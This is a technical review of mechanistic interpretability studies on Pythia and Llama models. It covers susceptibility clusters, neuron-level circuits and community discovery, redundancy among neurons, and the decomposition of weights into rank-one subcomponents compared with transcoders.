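Some of these separations may reflect document type more than how the symbol is used. The multiplication signs come largely from generated mathematics problems, and the asterisks used for emphasis come largely from scientific writing, so the words around them differ in many ways.

The dollar sign is stronger evidence. In scientific typesetting, the same symbol opens and closes a formula, and the two uses fall into separate clusters drawn from the same two sources. To predict the symbol correctly, the model has to track whether a formula is already open. Quotation marks in ordinary text also have separate clusters for opening and closing.

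#### Several tokens in one cluster

There are also clusters whose members have different predicted tokens but seem to share a role. Gordon and colleagues give six main examples. The last column below shows whether the members have the same input token, the one the model has just read:

| Predicted tokens | Where they occur | Same input token? |
|---|---|---|
| h, u, y, o, w | Variables after a multiplication sign | Yes, an asterisk |
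| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Exponents | Yes, a double asterisk |
| second, third, remainder | Mathematics problems | Yes, "the" |
| In, It, With, Since | Start of a sentence or line | Mostly a full stop or new line |
| will, must, should, would | After a subject | No |
| to, on, by, in | After a passive verb | No |

Gordon and colleagues treat all six clusters as evidence that the model generalizes beyond particular tokens. It does generalize across predicted tokens, but the input token is always the same in each of the first three clusters and nearly always the same in the fourth, so these four could be grouped by input token. Only the modal verbs and the prepositions clearly need to be described by role.

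The word "will" also shows that the two kinds of grouping can coexist. It shares one cluster with other modal verbs and has another of its own, which comes mostly from grant applications with sentences such as "This proposal will identify…". Neither the token nor its grammatical role is enough to explain both clusters.

### Linked clusters

Some clusters correspond to successive steps in a longer pattern. The clearest case is HTML, the language of web pages, where a piece of text might look like this:

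`<div class="menu">Home</div>`

Pythia-14M has separate clusters for the opening angle bracket, the tag name ("div"), the attribute ("class"), the equals sign with its quotation mark, and the bracket that ends the opening tag. Other clusters cover the bracket and slash that start the closing tag, the repeated name, and the final bracket. Predicting the second "div" requires information about the first, which may be many tokens earlier.

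Gordon and colleagues call such sets linked clusters because the reason for a prediction in one cluster can depend on an earlier token from another. They describe similar sequences in generated mathematics problems, blocks of computer code and multiple-choice questions. A mathematics problem begins with "Let" or "Suppose", continues with a variable and an instruction such as "Calculate", and may end with "True" or "False". Each step has its own clusters.

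These links are based on the order of tokens in the text. The researchers didn't test whether the model uses information from one step to make the prediction at the next, so linked clusters have not been shown to be circuits, but they do suggest where to look for one. For example, one could change the first "div" to another tag name and trace which heads alter the prediction of the second.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

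Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from existing sparse autoencoders to see whether another method finds the same patterns. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used ones for three layers of Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if, on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens, it was unusually active compared with nearby tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters.

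However, matches are much more common for some kinds of cluster than for others. In the paper's full list, 20 of the 23 clusters for fixed phrases have a matching feature. The appendix names 18 clusters as examples of more abstract patterns, such as modal verbs and superlatives, and only three of them have a match. The standard is harder for a mixed cluster to meet, because a single feature has to be active on nearly all its tokens. Even so, the gap means that the overall match rate is a poor guide to grouping by role.

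A match can also be less specific than it seems. The researchers measured each feature's activity when the model was reading a token, but the clusters group predictions of that token. A feature that detects "and" wherever it occurs could therefore match any cluster in which "and" is the predicted token, and one feature matches four such clusters. The matches for the asterisk are more specific, since one of its multiplication clusters and its emphasis cluster match different features.

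### Random noise as a control

The sampling procedure favours settings of the weights with a low loss. To find out whether this matters, Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis with nβ = 0, so that the changes to the weights were plain random noise:

| | Normal sampling | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average size | 976 | 567 |
| Average token entropy | 1.23 | 0.94 |
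| Variation along the main direction | 71% | 87% |

With random noise, the components' responses were more alike, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer had separate clusters. The clusters also contained fewer distinct tokens on average. Sampling that takes the loss into account therefore seems to reveal more of the grouping by role.

But random noise still produced 288 clusters, so much of the grouping doesn't depend on the special sampling. Repeating the clustering on an untrained model would show how much of the grouping depends on training, but the researchers didn't do this. This control would be useful because sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in networks with random weights.

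### Larger models and other limits

Gordon and colleagues also calculated susceptibilities for the same 780,000 predictions in five larger Pythia models. They first measured the conductance of the Pythia-14M clusters in each larger model's graph. It was well below 1 in every model, whereas random sets of predictions had a conductance of about 1.

But random sets are a weak baseline, because their members mostly have different predicted tokens. Predictions of "and" might form a fairly separate group in any model simply because they share a token. Comparing the real clusters with random sets that have the same mix of tokens would show whether finer distinctions, such as between two uses of an asterisk, also persist.

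The researchers then ran the clustering from the beginning on each model:

| Parameters in the model | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 358 | 254 | 311 | 241 | 249 |
| Components | 32 | 56 | 56 | 158 | 410 | 410 |

Almost all the clusters in the larger models were interpretable, but there were fewer of them, and most showed the same patterns as clusters in Pythia-14M. Larger models could be responding to so many patterns at once that their predictions no longer fall into distinct groups. The method could also be at fault, since sampling is harder with more weights and distances are noisier with more components. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

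Like the gradient method, the clustering puts each prediction in at most one cluster, although the researchers theorize that most predictions reflect a mixture of modes. Gordon and colleagues suggest splitting the vectors into shared parts, much as sparse autoencoders do with activations.

Cluster boundaries depend on choices such as the number of neighbours and the minimum cluster size. Gordon and colleagues report that reasonable changes to these choices have little effect on the overall results, though individual clusters may change. Baker and colleagues describe the effect of the sampling settings as poorly understood.

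All the models in the study belong to the Pythia family. Many of the clearest clusters come from peculiarities of their training text, the Pile, such as its generated mathematics problems and the email addresses of Enron employees, so a model trained on different text would probably have different clusters.

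## Grouping neurons that matter for the same predictions

The susceptibility clusters group predictions but don't identify the neurons behind them. Researchers can also find the neurons that matter for each prediction and group those that repeatedly matter for the same predictions. This only works well if a few neurons account for most of a prediction, and for some time the evidence suggested that a great many were needed.

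### Circuits made of plain neurons

That evidence came from the subject-verb agreement task in Pythia-70M, where Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than autoencoder features to account for the model's performance. However, they used "neuron" for any single entry of a vector inside the model, whether or not it came from a nonlinear function. In Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of entries of the feed-forward block's output with circuits made of neurons in the usual sense, the hidden units before W_out mixes them together. The circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller.

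To find a circuit, they used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the model's preference m, which is the score of the right verb form ("are") minus that of the wrong one ("is"). A neuron's attribution is the difference between its activations on the two openings, multiplied by the rate at which m changes with the activation. They averaged this over 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, kept the neurons with the highest attribution, and set the others to their average activation. On 40 new pairs, they calculated

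faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.2 with nothing and 3.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 3.4/3.8, or 0.89. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same ratio should be close to 0.

A plain gradient can poorly estimate the effect of a large change, so the attribution method matters too. Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which needs only one gradient. RelP calculates it in a simplified version of the model that treats attention weights and other nonlinear factors as constants, fixed at their values for the current input. Llama's gated neurons still multiply two quantities, which would double their attribution, so RelP halves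 the gradient. For example, if the quantities are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but raising both by 1% raises the activation by about 2%, so the attribution would be 12 without the halving.

With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. This makes the neuron circuit as sparse as one made of autoencoder features. A neuron at two positions counts as two.

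Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They suggest that gated feed-forward blocks may help a model hold more features while staying sparse. Pythia's blocks have no gates, so Pythia-70M might need larger neuron circuits than Llama even with the better method.

The neurons in these circuits track grammatical number more than particular words, and they group by role, both for the noun the model has read and for the verb it is about to predict. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers, and one of them fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model has to choose the verb, the most important neurons are in the last few layers and relate to the verb's form.

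### Sorting the neurons within a circuit

Even 200 neurons are too many to interpret one by one, so the next step is to group them. Arora and colleagues first did this by hand for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, and sorted 23 of the clearest into six groups. One group responds to "Dallas" in the question, and another promotes the answer, "Austin". A third group represents Texas, which is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed this group, the model output the capitals of other states.

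Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the sorting. For each neuron, they calculate how much each token in the prompt contributes to its activation and how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely next token. Two neurons get one similarity score for their inputs, a, and one for their outputs, b. The method sets negative scores to zero and combines the two as

2ab / (a + b)

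Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of 0.1 have a combined similarity of only 0.18, whereas a simple average would be 0.5. Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups. It would therefore separate a neuron that detects "Dallas" and promotes Texan cities from one that detects "Dallas" and promotes airline names, although grouping by input token alone would put them together.

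### Finding communities in ten million prompts

Such circuits begin with a task that a researcher has chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons that matter together across a large and varied collection of text, and only then asked what each group does. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. This is over 500 times as many as Pythia-14M and over 60 times as many as GPT-2 small, so the results may not hold for small models. The procedure has five steps:

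1. Collect 10 million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million that target code, quiz questions, foreign languages and memorised passages.
2. At the last token of each prompt, calculate every neuron's attribution (activation times gradient) for the top prediction. Keep the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
3. For every pair of neurons, count the prompts on which both made the top five, and convert the count to a z-score. Link the pair if the count is at least 5 and the z-score at least 8.
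4. Divide this network into communities with the Leiden algorithm, at six different resolutions, and pool the results.
5. Remove 17 "always on" neurons, which make the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and discard communities with more than 128 neurons.

The model has 32 layers, but the researchers left out the last two because attribution there is spread over more neurons.

#### Why raw counts mislead

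Two neurons that often make the top five will often do so on the same prompts, even if they have nothing to do with each other. A z-score corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce. If two neurons make the top five on n₁ and n₂ of N prompts, independently of each other, the expected number of shared prompts is E = n₁n₂/N. The standard deviation is about √(E(1 − E/N)), and the z-score is the observed count minus E, divided by the standard deviation. With 10 million prompts and invented counts:

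| | Prompts for each neuron | Expected together | Observed together | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two common neurons | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,500 | 1.6 |
| Two uncommon neurons | 2,000 | 0.4 | 40 | 63 |
| Two rare neurons | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 32 |

The common neurons share over 2,000 times as many prompts as the uncommon ones, but this is hardly more than expected by chance, so they get no link. The uncommon neurons share 100 times as many prompts as expected. A minimum count is also necessary because a single shared prompt between two rare neurons gives a z-score of 32, as the last row shows.

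A z-score measures how unlikely an excess is, not how large. If the two common neurons shared 103,000 prompts, only 3% more than expected, their z-score would be 9.5 and they would get a link.

#### Choosing the size of the groups

The Leiden algorithm searches for the division of the network with the highest total score. In the version that Shilov and colleagues used, a group's score is the sum of the z-scores on its links minus the resolution, γ, for every pair of members, linked or not. Suppose the link between neurons A and B has a z-score of 600, and C's links to A and B each have a z-score of 100. Including C in their group adds 200 to the score and subtracts 2γ, so C joins if γ is 64 but not if γ is 256.

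Higher values of γ therefore give smaller, more tightly linked groups. No single value suits every behaviour, so the researchers used 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024.

### Three causal tests

At this stage, a community is only a set of neurons that tend to be important on the same prompts. Shilov and colleagues tested each one on another 10 million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token and measuring the KL divergence from the original prediction:

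| Test | Neurons set to zero, in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

A community has to pass all three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. The layer test is needed because if a prediction didn't depend on the feed-forward neurons in some layer at all, keeping any handful of them would preserve it, and passing the sufficiency test would be meaningless.

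Even with this safeguard, a community that passes the sufficiency test doesn't produce the prediction alone. Attention heads still work as usual in every layer, and so do the feed-forward neurons outside the chosen layers. Passing shows only that the model can make the prediction without the other feed-forward neurons in the chosen layers.

The researchers tried every run of consecutive entries in a community's list of layers. A community with neurons in six layers has 21 such runs, and so 21 chances to pass.

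### The community for "an"

The method's best result is the community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Nearly all the prompts on which this community passed the tests ended in "an", always as the article rather than as part of a longer word.

High purity doesn't guarantee that a community matters for most uses of its token, so Shilov and colleagues also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without regard to whether the community had passed on them. They tested six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14:

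| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six community neurons and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

The probability of the model's top word averaged 0.57. Removing the community changed it by an average of 0.42, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. When only the community and the "always on" neurons were left, the probability changed by an average of just 0.08. These ten neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, therefore account for nearly all of what the layers contribute to the prediction.

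Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all 86,016 neurons. This may be because the other neurons keep promoting words that don't fit after "an", with nothing to counteract them, but the researchers didn't test this.

Removing the community hardly changed the model's predictions on some prompts. After "to give you an", the model still predicts "example", presumably because the rest of the phrase is enough. Even for a group this closely tied to one input token, context determines whether a prediction depends on the community.

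Arora and colleagues had already excluded three of the four "always on" neurons from their own circuits because they appeared in every task and at many positions. They are probably not specific to "an", but the test doesn't show that the other six neurons would be sufficient without them.

### Redundancy within a group

Six neurons have 64 possible subsets, including the empty one, and Shilov and colleagues tested them all on 100 prompts that the community had passed. They kept the "always on" neurons and set everything else in the six layers to zero. Some of the results:

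| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the effect by itself, but removing it from the full group of six changes almost nothing. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which several neurons push in the same direction and a few of them are enough.

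Other communities are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Redundancy also appears in smaller models and in other kinds of groups. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step's answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step's question. This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases.

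Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results, so this difference is only suggestive.

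Attention heads can also replace each other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied the GPT-2 small circuit that completes "Tom gave the keys to" with "Ann". When the researchers removed the heads that normally supply the name, backup heads nearly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. On the same task, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that both reach perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

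A group of neurons that passes a sufficiency test may not be the only group in the model that would pass. If a search returns different neurons for two tokens, it is therefore risky to conclude that the tokens use different circuits, because the search may have found two of several interchangeable groups.

### How many prompts the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if some community passes all three tests in at least one layer. By this measure, the communities explain 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Stricter requirements reduce the figure:

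| Requirement | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least eight layers, at most 16 neurons | 2.5% |

With thousands of communities and many choices of layers, some prompts will pass by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which kept each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller run, these shuffled communities explained about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Some shuffled communities may pass because they contain a neuron that produces most of the effect by itself, like the one in layer 14.

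In the same run, attribution was a better starting point than activity. When the researchers selected the most active neurons instead, the resulting communities explained only 2.5–2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups, whose neurons had been important for some predictions. Communities based on gradients without activations explained 6.3%. Neurons that fire together on a token are therefore often not the ones the prediction depends on.

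About nine in ten prompts remain unexplained. Their predictions may depend on many neurons, mainly on attention, or on small groups of neurons that the method failed to find.

### Which communities follow a token

To find out what the communities do, Shilov and colleagues gave a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, up to 100 prompts for each of 5,281 communities, with the predictions before and after ablation. It sorted the communities into eight classes:

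| Class | Example | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completing "make up" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a bracket | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promoting football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Continuing "arch" to "archives" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
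| Retrieval and computation | Adding two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | Choosing "is" or "are" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | Effects with no common pattern | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Few communities involve grammar, but each applies to many prompts. Many involve common phrases, and each of these applies to few prompts, because a language has thousands of such phrases and most are individually rare.

The two largest classes make up more than 60% of the communities and seem to be about particular tokens, but the class names leave out important differences. "Common phrases" combines four finer labels: groups that complete a single fixed phrase; groups that promote the same token after different triggers, which is grouping by predicted token; groups that respond to one trigger word and select different continuations, which is closer to grouping by input token; and groups that choose a word by its meaning.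 The published shares don't separate these labels, so we can't tell from them how many communities group by input token and how many by predicted token.

Shilov and colleagues warn that some of the labels may be wrong or too broad, and they present the classes as an illustration, not a measurement. They also told the language model how common two of the labels should be, based on a manual review of 1,378 communities, and this may have influenced the labels it chose.

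Individual communities show more clearly what depends on a token and what depends on context:

| Community | Neurons | Input token | Predicted token | What the context determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words after "an" | 6 | "an" | Any word that begins with a vowel | Which word |
| "there is" or "there are" | 9 | "there" | "is" or "are" | Which of the two |
| Suppressing "fraction" | 2 | Varies | "fraction" or "fractions", made less likely | Very little |
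| "each other" | 6 | Varies | "each" | Whether the phrase fits |
| Copying | 7 | Varies | A name from earlier in the text | Which name |

The two neurons that suppress "fraction" are the simplest case. After "we could conceivably give", the model assigns "fractions" a probability of 0.21, and removing the two neurons raises it to 0.74. They lower the probability of the same word across many unrelated contexts. Both are in layer 29, and communities that raise or lower particular tokens are generally concentrated in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that suppression neurons in GPT-2 medium are most common near the end of the model.

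The "each other" community also has a fixed predicted token, "each", but it promotes that token only where "each other" would fit, not in phrases like "each farmer". After "farmers often come together to help", the intact model predicts "each", and without the community it predicts "their". The community's purity by predicted token would be near 1, but knowing the token wouldn't be enough to predict when the community matters.

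The input token also only partly explains the "there" community. It accounts for why the group is involved, but not which verb the group selects. After "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the model predicts "are" with near certainty, but without the group's nine neurons it predicts "is".

Copying has no fixed input or output token. In a text about malware disguised as Delta.exe, the seven neurons let the model repeat "Delta", and without them it predicts "location". The same neurons would have to promote a different name in a different text, so one can describe the group only by its role. The group may receive the name from induction heads, but Shilov and colleagues didn't test this connection.

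### What the method can miss or misjudge

The method computes attributions and ablates neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so it can't find groups that work across several positions. To complete "2+5=", for example, some neurons might process the numbers at their own tokens, and others might add them at the equals sign. The method could find only the neurons that do the addition.

The *ADAG* study suggests that this omission is substantial. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributes most to a prediction is at a position before the last token. Many token detectors are in these early layers, so community discovery may miss much of their contribution and make predictions look less dependent on earlier input tokens than they are.

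Setting neurons to zero can also exaggerate their importance. In another experiment, Yavuz gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model needed, not information about a particular city.

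Shilov and colleagues' necessity test also replaces activations with zeros. The other two tests keep the "always on" neurons, which partly solves the problem, but a neuron could be constant within one type of text without being important on 20% of all prompts. A useful check for the "an" community would be to replace its activations with those from prompts that end in "a". Activations from other prompts that end in "an" would be less informative, because a group that only signals "a vowel comes next" should have similar activations on all of them.

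The Leiden algorithm also puts each neuron in just one community at each resolution. A neuron that takes part in two behaviours is therefore grouped with only one of them, which can split the other group. Combining six resolutions allows some overlap between communities, but only across resolutions. If many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, as the superposition hypothesis implies, the method will split more groups than if most neurons respond mainly to one pattern.

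Finally, the communities depend on the text. A link requires at least five shared prompts, so behaviours rare in the sample can't produce a community, and Shilov and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to the data chosen. They suggest that models reserve small groups of neurons for frequent tasks that need an exact answer, such as agreement or closing brackets, because such groups use up capacity. A small model has less capacity, so it might have fewer of these groups. But frequent tasks are also the easiest for the method to find, which may partly explain why they are prominent among the communities.

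## Grouping pieces of the weight matrices

Neuron communities are groups of whole neurons, so they can't separate two unrelated jobs that a single neuron does. Parameter decomposition instead learns to split the weight matrices into pieces. It can divide one neuron's weights among several pieces, and one piece can include weights from many neurons.

Each piece, or subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix that reads its input along V and writes its output along U, so all its outputs lie on a single line. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in countless ways, and it is hard to find a sum that reflects how the model uses the matrix.

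### Two tokens that share a matrix

Suppose a matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the model uses it on only two tokens, "king" with the embedding (1, 1) and "seven" with the embedding (1, −1). The outputs are (3, 1) for "king" and (1, 3) for "seven". If each row belonged to a neuron, both neurons would respond to both tokens. But the matrix is also the sum of two subcomponents that each serve one token:

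| | Reads along V | Writes along U | Output for "king" | Output for "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subcomponent | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Second subcomponent | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Whole matrix | | | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Removing the second subcomponent whenever the model reads "king" would change nothing. We could also split the matrix into its two rows, which are rank-one pieces too, but then each token would need both. Training therefore has to favour splits in which the model needs few pieces at a time.

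The method can also separate features in superposition. Goodfire reports that it recovered one subcomponent for each of the five feature directions in a toy model that represents five features in a two-dimensional space.

### Causal importance

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the first version of the method to use rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. It defines a subcomponent's causal importance, g, by how far one can ablate it on a given input without changing the model's output. A subcomponent has to stay if g is 1, and one should be able to remove any amount of it if g is 0.

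To check this, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is always 1, and if g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, g on "king" is 1 for the first subcomponent and 0 for the second, and the output is (3, 1) for every choice of r. With the split into rows, setting g to 0 for the second row would give the output (3, r), which is right only when r is 1. Both rows would therefore need an importance of 1.

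Training has three aims: the subcomponents should add up to the original matrices, the masked model should produce the same output as the original, and the importances should be as small as possible. The split into tokens meets the last aim better than the split into rows because it needs one piece per token instead of two.

A second network learns to predict the importances. In SPD, each subcomponent had its own tiny network, whose only input was how strongly that subcomponent responded. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, point out that such a network would have to treat both occurrences of "bank" alike in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". They added a small attention layer so that importance could depend on the surrounding text.

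In adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the 2026 method that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to the four-layer model, a single transformer reads the model's hidden activations at every position and predicts all the importances together. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The transformer uses later positions because a piece that acts on one token may matter only if a certain word follows. An importance can therefore depend on both earlier and later context, even for a piece that responds to a single word.

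### From random to adversarial ablations

SPD chooses r at random. This tests the average effect of ablations, but it can miss combinations that do serious damage. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change the score of the right token by 0.1, with half raising it and half lowering it. With random masks, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.3. Removing all 50 subcomponents that raise the score and keeping the 50 that lower it would reduce the score by 5.

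When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without a safeguard against this, they could find masks that made the predictions worse than random. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r to make the masked model's output as wrong as possible. The subcomponents and importances must keep the output accurate under both random and adversarial masks.

An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test. If a model stores features in superposition, its unused parts always add a little noise, and the adversary could pick out the noise that harms one prediction. In training, the adversary therefore keeps one set of choices and adjusts it slightly on every new batch of text, which pushes the choices towards weaknesses that many texts share.

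VPD also discourages subcomponents that do several jobs. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix, and if the model never uses both at once, SPD's loss does not favour separating them. VPD adds a penalty of roughly n log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of positions at which a subcomponent is important. Because this grows slightly faster than n, one subcomponent important at 1,000 positions incurs a penalty of about 9,970, while two that are each important at 500 incur about 8,970 together. The penalty makes subcomponents narrower, so some of their specialisation may come from the method rather than the model.

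### The four-layer model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of their 67-million-parameter model, but not the embedding table. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use:

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Average number active at one position | Share of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
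| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

"Active" means that a piece's causal importance is above zero. The matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so 205 rank-one pieces are about 1% of what the model could use at one position. Pieces in layer 0 are, on average, active on a smaller share of tokens than pieces in later layers. This would fit with the many single-word neurons that other studies found in early layers, although a piece that is active on few tokens is not necessarily tied to a particular token.

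How well these pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones remain. In the table below, "training recovered" is the share of the original training after which the model was equally good:

| What remains | Prediction error (nats) | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
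| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 takes the model back to where it was after about an eighth of its training, so the 205 pieces account for most of its basic ability but leave out much of what it learned later. Even all the subcomponents together don't quite match the original model, because they don't account for a small part of each matrix.

The gap is more serious when an adversary searches for harmful masks. The KL divergence from the original predictions reached 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so at 40.2 the model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. The adversary did all this damage by ablating pieces that the method had marked as wholly or partly unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a better decomposition could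 withstand more attacks than theirs, though they don't think one should withstand every possible attack.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to VPD is to replace each feed-forward block with a transcoder, which imitates the block using a few active features. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD raised the prediction error less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But this comparison gives VPD an advantage, because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to copy each layer's output.

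When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than VPD, but only in the setting they were trained for. There are two natural ways to test several transcoders at once. Each can receive the original model's activations, or it can receive activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. The rises in prediction error were:

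| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each block does. VPD is more stable because its pieces are parts of the original weights and run through the original nonlinear functions.

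VPD also avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Splitting would make it hard to say how a model groups tokens, since a large enough dictionary could give "dog" and "Dog" separate features even if the model treated them alike. When the per-layer transcoders' dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, 57% of the features in the smaller version had more than one close match in the larger one. The figure for VPD was 2.7% after an eightfold increase in capacity. The number of subcomponents in use, under a slightly different definition of "in use", stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at every capacity.

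However, repeated runs of VPD don't find quite the same pieces. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. It was about 0.5 for the reading or writing directions alone. Transcoders trained on each layer's output scored 0.81 on a comparable measure. A single subcomponent may thus come from one of several equally good ways to divide the same computation, so we should be cautious about treating the 10,000 pieces as the model's true parts.

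### What the pieces respond to

To measure whether subcomponents are interpretable, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's output, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Including these low values made the scores much worse, but ignoring them hardly affected the prediction error, so they seem to be mostly noise.

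A high score means that the texts have something in common, which need not be a token. The pieces of attention layer 1, the second of the four, include several kinds of grouping. In this layer, query and key matrices determine where each head looks, and value and output matrices determine what it copies:

| Subcomponent | Where it is active or important | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Key 218 | "it", with or without a capital or leading space | Input token |
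| Key 290 | New lines and end-of-text markers | Input token |
| Value 42 | "and", "or", "but", "&" | Role |
| Value 178 | "December", "South", "2002", "long", "far" | Role (place in time or space) |
| Output 983 | Titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers | Context |
| Key 315 | Mostly the first few tokens of a text | Position |
| Query 316 | 97% of all tokens | None |

Query 316 helps most of the layer's heads attend to recent tokens, whatever those tokens are. Ablating it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query pieces had no such effect.

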